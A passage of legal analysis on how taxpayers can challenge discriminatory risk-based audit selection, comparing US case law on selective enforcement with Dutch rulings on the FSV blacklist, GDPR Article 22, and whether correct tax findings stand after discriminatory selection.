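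If the IRS demands more tax after an audit, the taxpayer can challenge the amount in the US Tax Court. But since *Greenberg's Express v. Commissioner* (1974), that court has generally refused to examine why the IRS selected someone for audit. It decides for itself what the person owes, so a flawed reason for starting the audit normally doesn't affect the result. The court said it might make exceptions where the IRS violates constitutional rights.

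Proving such a violation is difficult. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), Black defendants charged with dealing crack cocaine suspected that prosecutors had chosen them because of their race. They showed that the defendant was Black in all 24 crack cases the local federal public defender's office closed in 1991. The Supreme Court refused to make prosecutors hand over their records, because the defendants had not identified people of other races whom prosecutors could have charged but did not.

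This requirement is especially hard to meet when a tool selects the cases. Defendants need evidence about similar people the tool passed over, but the agency usually has not examined those people. Random audits can supply some of this evidence, as they did for Elzayn and colleagues' study of racial disparities in IRS audits.

A claimant must also prove a discriminatory purpose. In *Wayte v. United States* (1985), the government had prosecuted men who failed to register for a possible military draft only if they reported themselves or others reported them. This method mainly selected vocal opponents of the draft. The Supreme Court upheld it because the government had not chosen it to punish their protest, even if it knew whom the method would affect.

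The IRS's Dependent Database does not use race as an input, so the audit disparities alone would probably not prove a constitutional violation. In the Netherlands, by contrast, similar statistics shifted the burden of proof to the tax administration.

### Whether a correct finding stands

Suppose a tax authority selects a man's return because of his ethnic origin and finds that he deducted €3,000 in gifts he never made. He has suffered discrimination, but he also owes the tax. The Dutch Supreme Court addressed this problem on 10 December 2021, in rulings on taxpayers affected by the tax administration's FSV blacklist.

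The court held that a correction generally stands even if the administration broke data protection rules when it recorded or used information about the taxpayer. But if the selection violated a fundamental right, for example by discriminating on the basis of origin or religion, a judge may have to set the correction aside even though the return was wrong.

According to Çapkurt, courts exclude unlawfully obtained evidence if the authorities' conduct was so contrary to what people may expect of a properly acting government that using the evidence would be unacceptable under any circumstances. Breaches of fundamental rights usually meet this test, but a breach of the GDPR does not automatically meet it. A taxpayer who proved only that selection violated Article 22 might therefore still have to pay.

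There is a good case for letting correct findings stand, because other people have to pay the same tax and the discrimination did not create the debt. But if every correct finding stood, an agency could select people by ethnic origin and keep all the money it recovered. Setting findings aside for serious violations gives the agency a reason not to discriminate.

Taxpayers still have to find out why they were selected. In a 2020 case, the city of Eindhoven could not explain why it had considered a person's address worth investigating. The Central Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for most social security cases, therefore could not assess whether the risk profiling respected the right to private life. The case supports the data protection authority's condition that agencies tell people about selection, even if Çapkurt is right that the condition does not affect whether Article 22 applies.

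Setting findings aside doesn't help people who made no mistake. If a discriminatory tool selects 100 people and officials find errors in 30 returns, the remedy could cancel 30 debts. The other 70 people have no correction to challenge, although they faced the same discrimination and may have waited months for their money. They can seek compensation under the GDPR if it was breached, but they must prove that the breach harmed them. Many will never learn that a tool selected them.
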